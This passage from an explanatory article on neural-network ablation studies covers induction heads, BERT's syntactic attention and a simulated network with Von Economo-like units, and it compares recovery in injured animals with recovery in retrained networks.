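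By the end, only one head in the altered model had ever matched repeated sequences strongly, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal one. The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that could not be solved by copying a sequence, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the altered model and 20.6% for the normal one. When the examples never included the correct answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%.

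Strong induction heads are therefore not needed for this kind of in-context learning to develop, although weaker ones may still contribute. The sharp improvement that coincides with their formation seems to reflect copying instead. Earlier researchers had measured this improvement by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden gain disappeared when they left out tokens that could be copied.

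Suppression did more harm in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads learn to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss:

*new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words*

A model penalized for this attention pattern throughout training (positive λ) chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, compared with 74% for a normal model. The researchers conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. This is too strong as a general claim, because guessing would give 50%, so much of the ability developed despite the penalty. The penalty also blocked a useful route for information between words, whether or not the model would have used it for grammar.

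When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the model became slightly better than normal at predicting words, though the advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted it much later, the attention pattern no longer appeared suddenly as it usually does, apparently because the model had already learned another strategy.

A network that could have learned a task without a part can come to depend on that part during training. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes a small simulated network that includes units modelled on a rare type of large brain cell. All 13 networks trained without these units learned the task. But one of them, which reached 99.5% accuracy without the units, reached only 53% when it began with them and lost them at epoch 5. When it lost them at epoch 10 or later, its accuracy was between 89% and 99%. The researchers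 suggest that the other units had started to rely on signals from these units. One network is slim evidence for that explanation, but the example shows why failure after removal does not prove that the part was needed for the ability to develop.

### Comparing animals, fixed networks and retrained networks

Compensation takes different forms in injured animals, in networks with fixed weights and in retrained networks.

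| | Injured animal | Network with fixed weights | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Excitability, synapses and sometimes wiring | Outputs of later components | Weights, and therefore outputs |
| How fast | Minutes to months | Within one forward pass | Over many training steps |
| What drives the change | Activity, chemical signals and practice | The altered input to later components | Error on the training data |
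| Can the experimenter restore the intact system exactly? | No | Yes, by lifting the ablation | Yes, from a saved copy of the weights |
| Can the experimenter record every part? | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with animals is most useful for designing experiments. Neuroscientists learned to test soon after a lesion and again much later, to vary how much an animal practices, and to remove the part suspected of taking over the lost function. All three methods are easier to apply to retrained networks because a network, unlike an animal, can be copied. An experimenter can save the weights after every epoch, retrain identical copies on different data, and ablate the suspected substitute in an intact copy as a control.

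The comparison is less reliable for explaining how recovery happens. Gradient descent adjusts every trainable weight to reduce an error measured at the output, whereas sprouting and homeostatic regulation may depend only on local conditions. Retraining also requires examples of the task, so it is more like relearning through practice than like the recovery of finches that regained their song without singing.

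Changes in wiring are also only loosely comparable in networks and animals. Retraining normally adjusts connections that the network's design already provides, as recruitment does in an animal. But a weight can grow from almost zero to have a large effect, which may look more like sprouting. BERT and young brain tissue both adapt better at some stages than at others. In BERT, the limit seems to come from a competing strategy, while in the spinal cord it comes partly from molecules that inhibit growth.

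Rates of recovery in networks are a poor guide to recovery in patients. Researchers still disagree about how far the injured brain can reorganise its functions and whether doing so helps or harms, according to the review *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025). VGG-19's recovery within one epoch does not help settle either question, because a brain has no record of its correct outputs from which to compute an error for every synapse.
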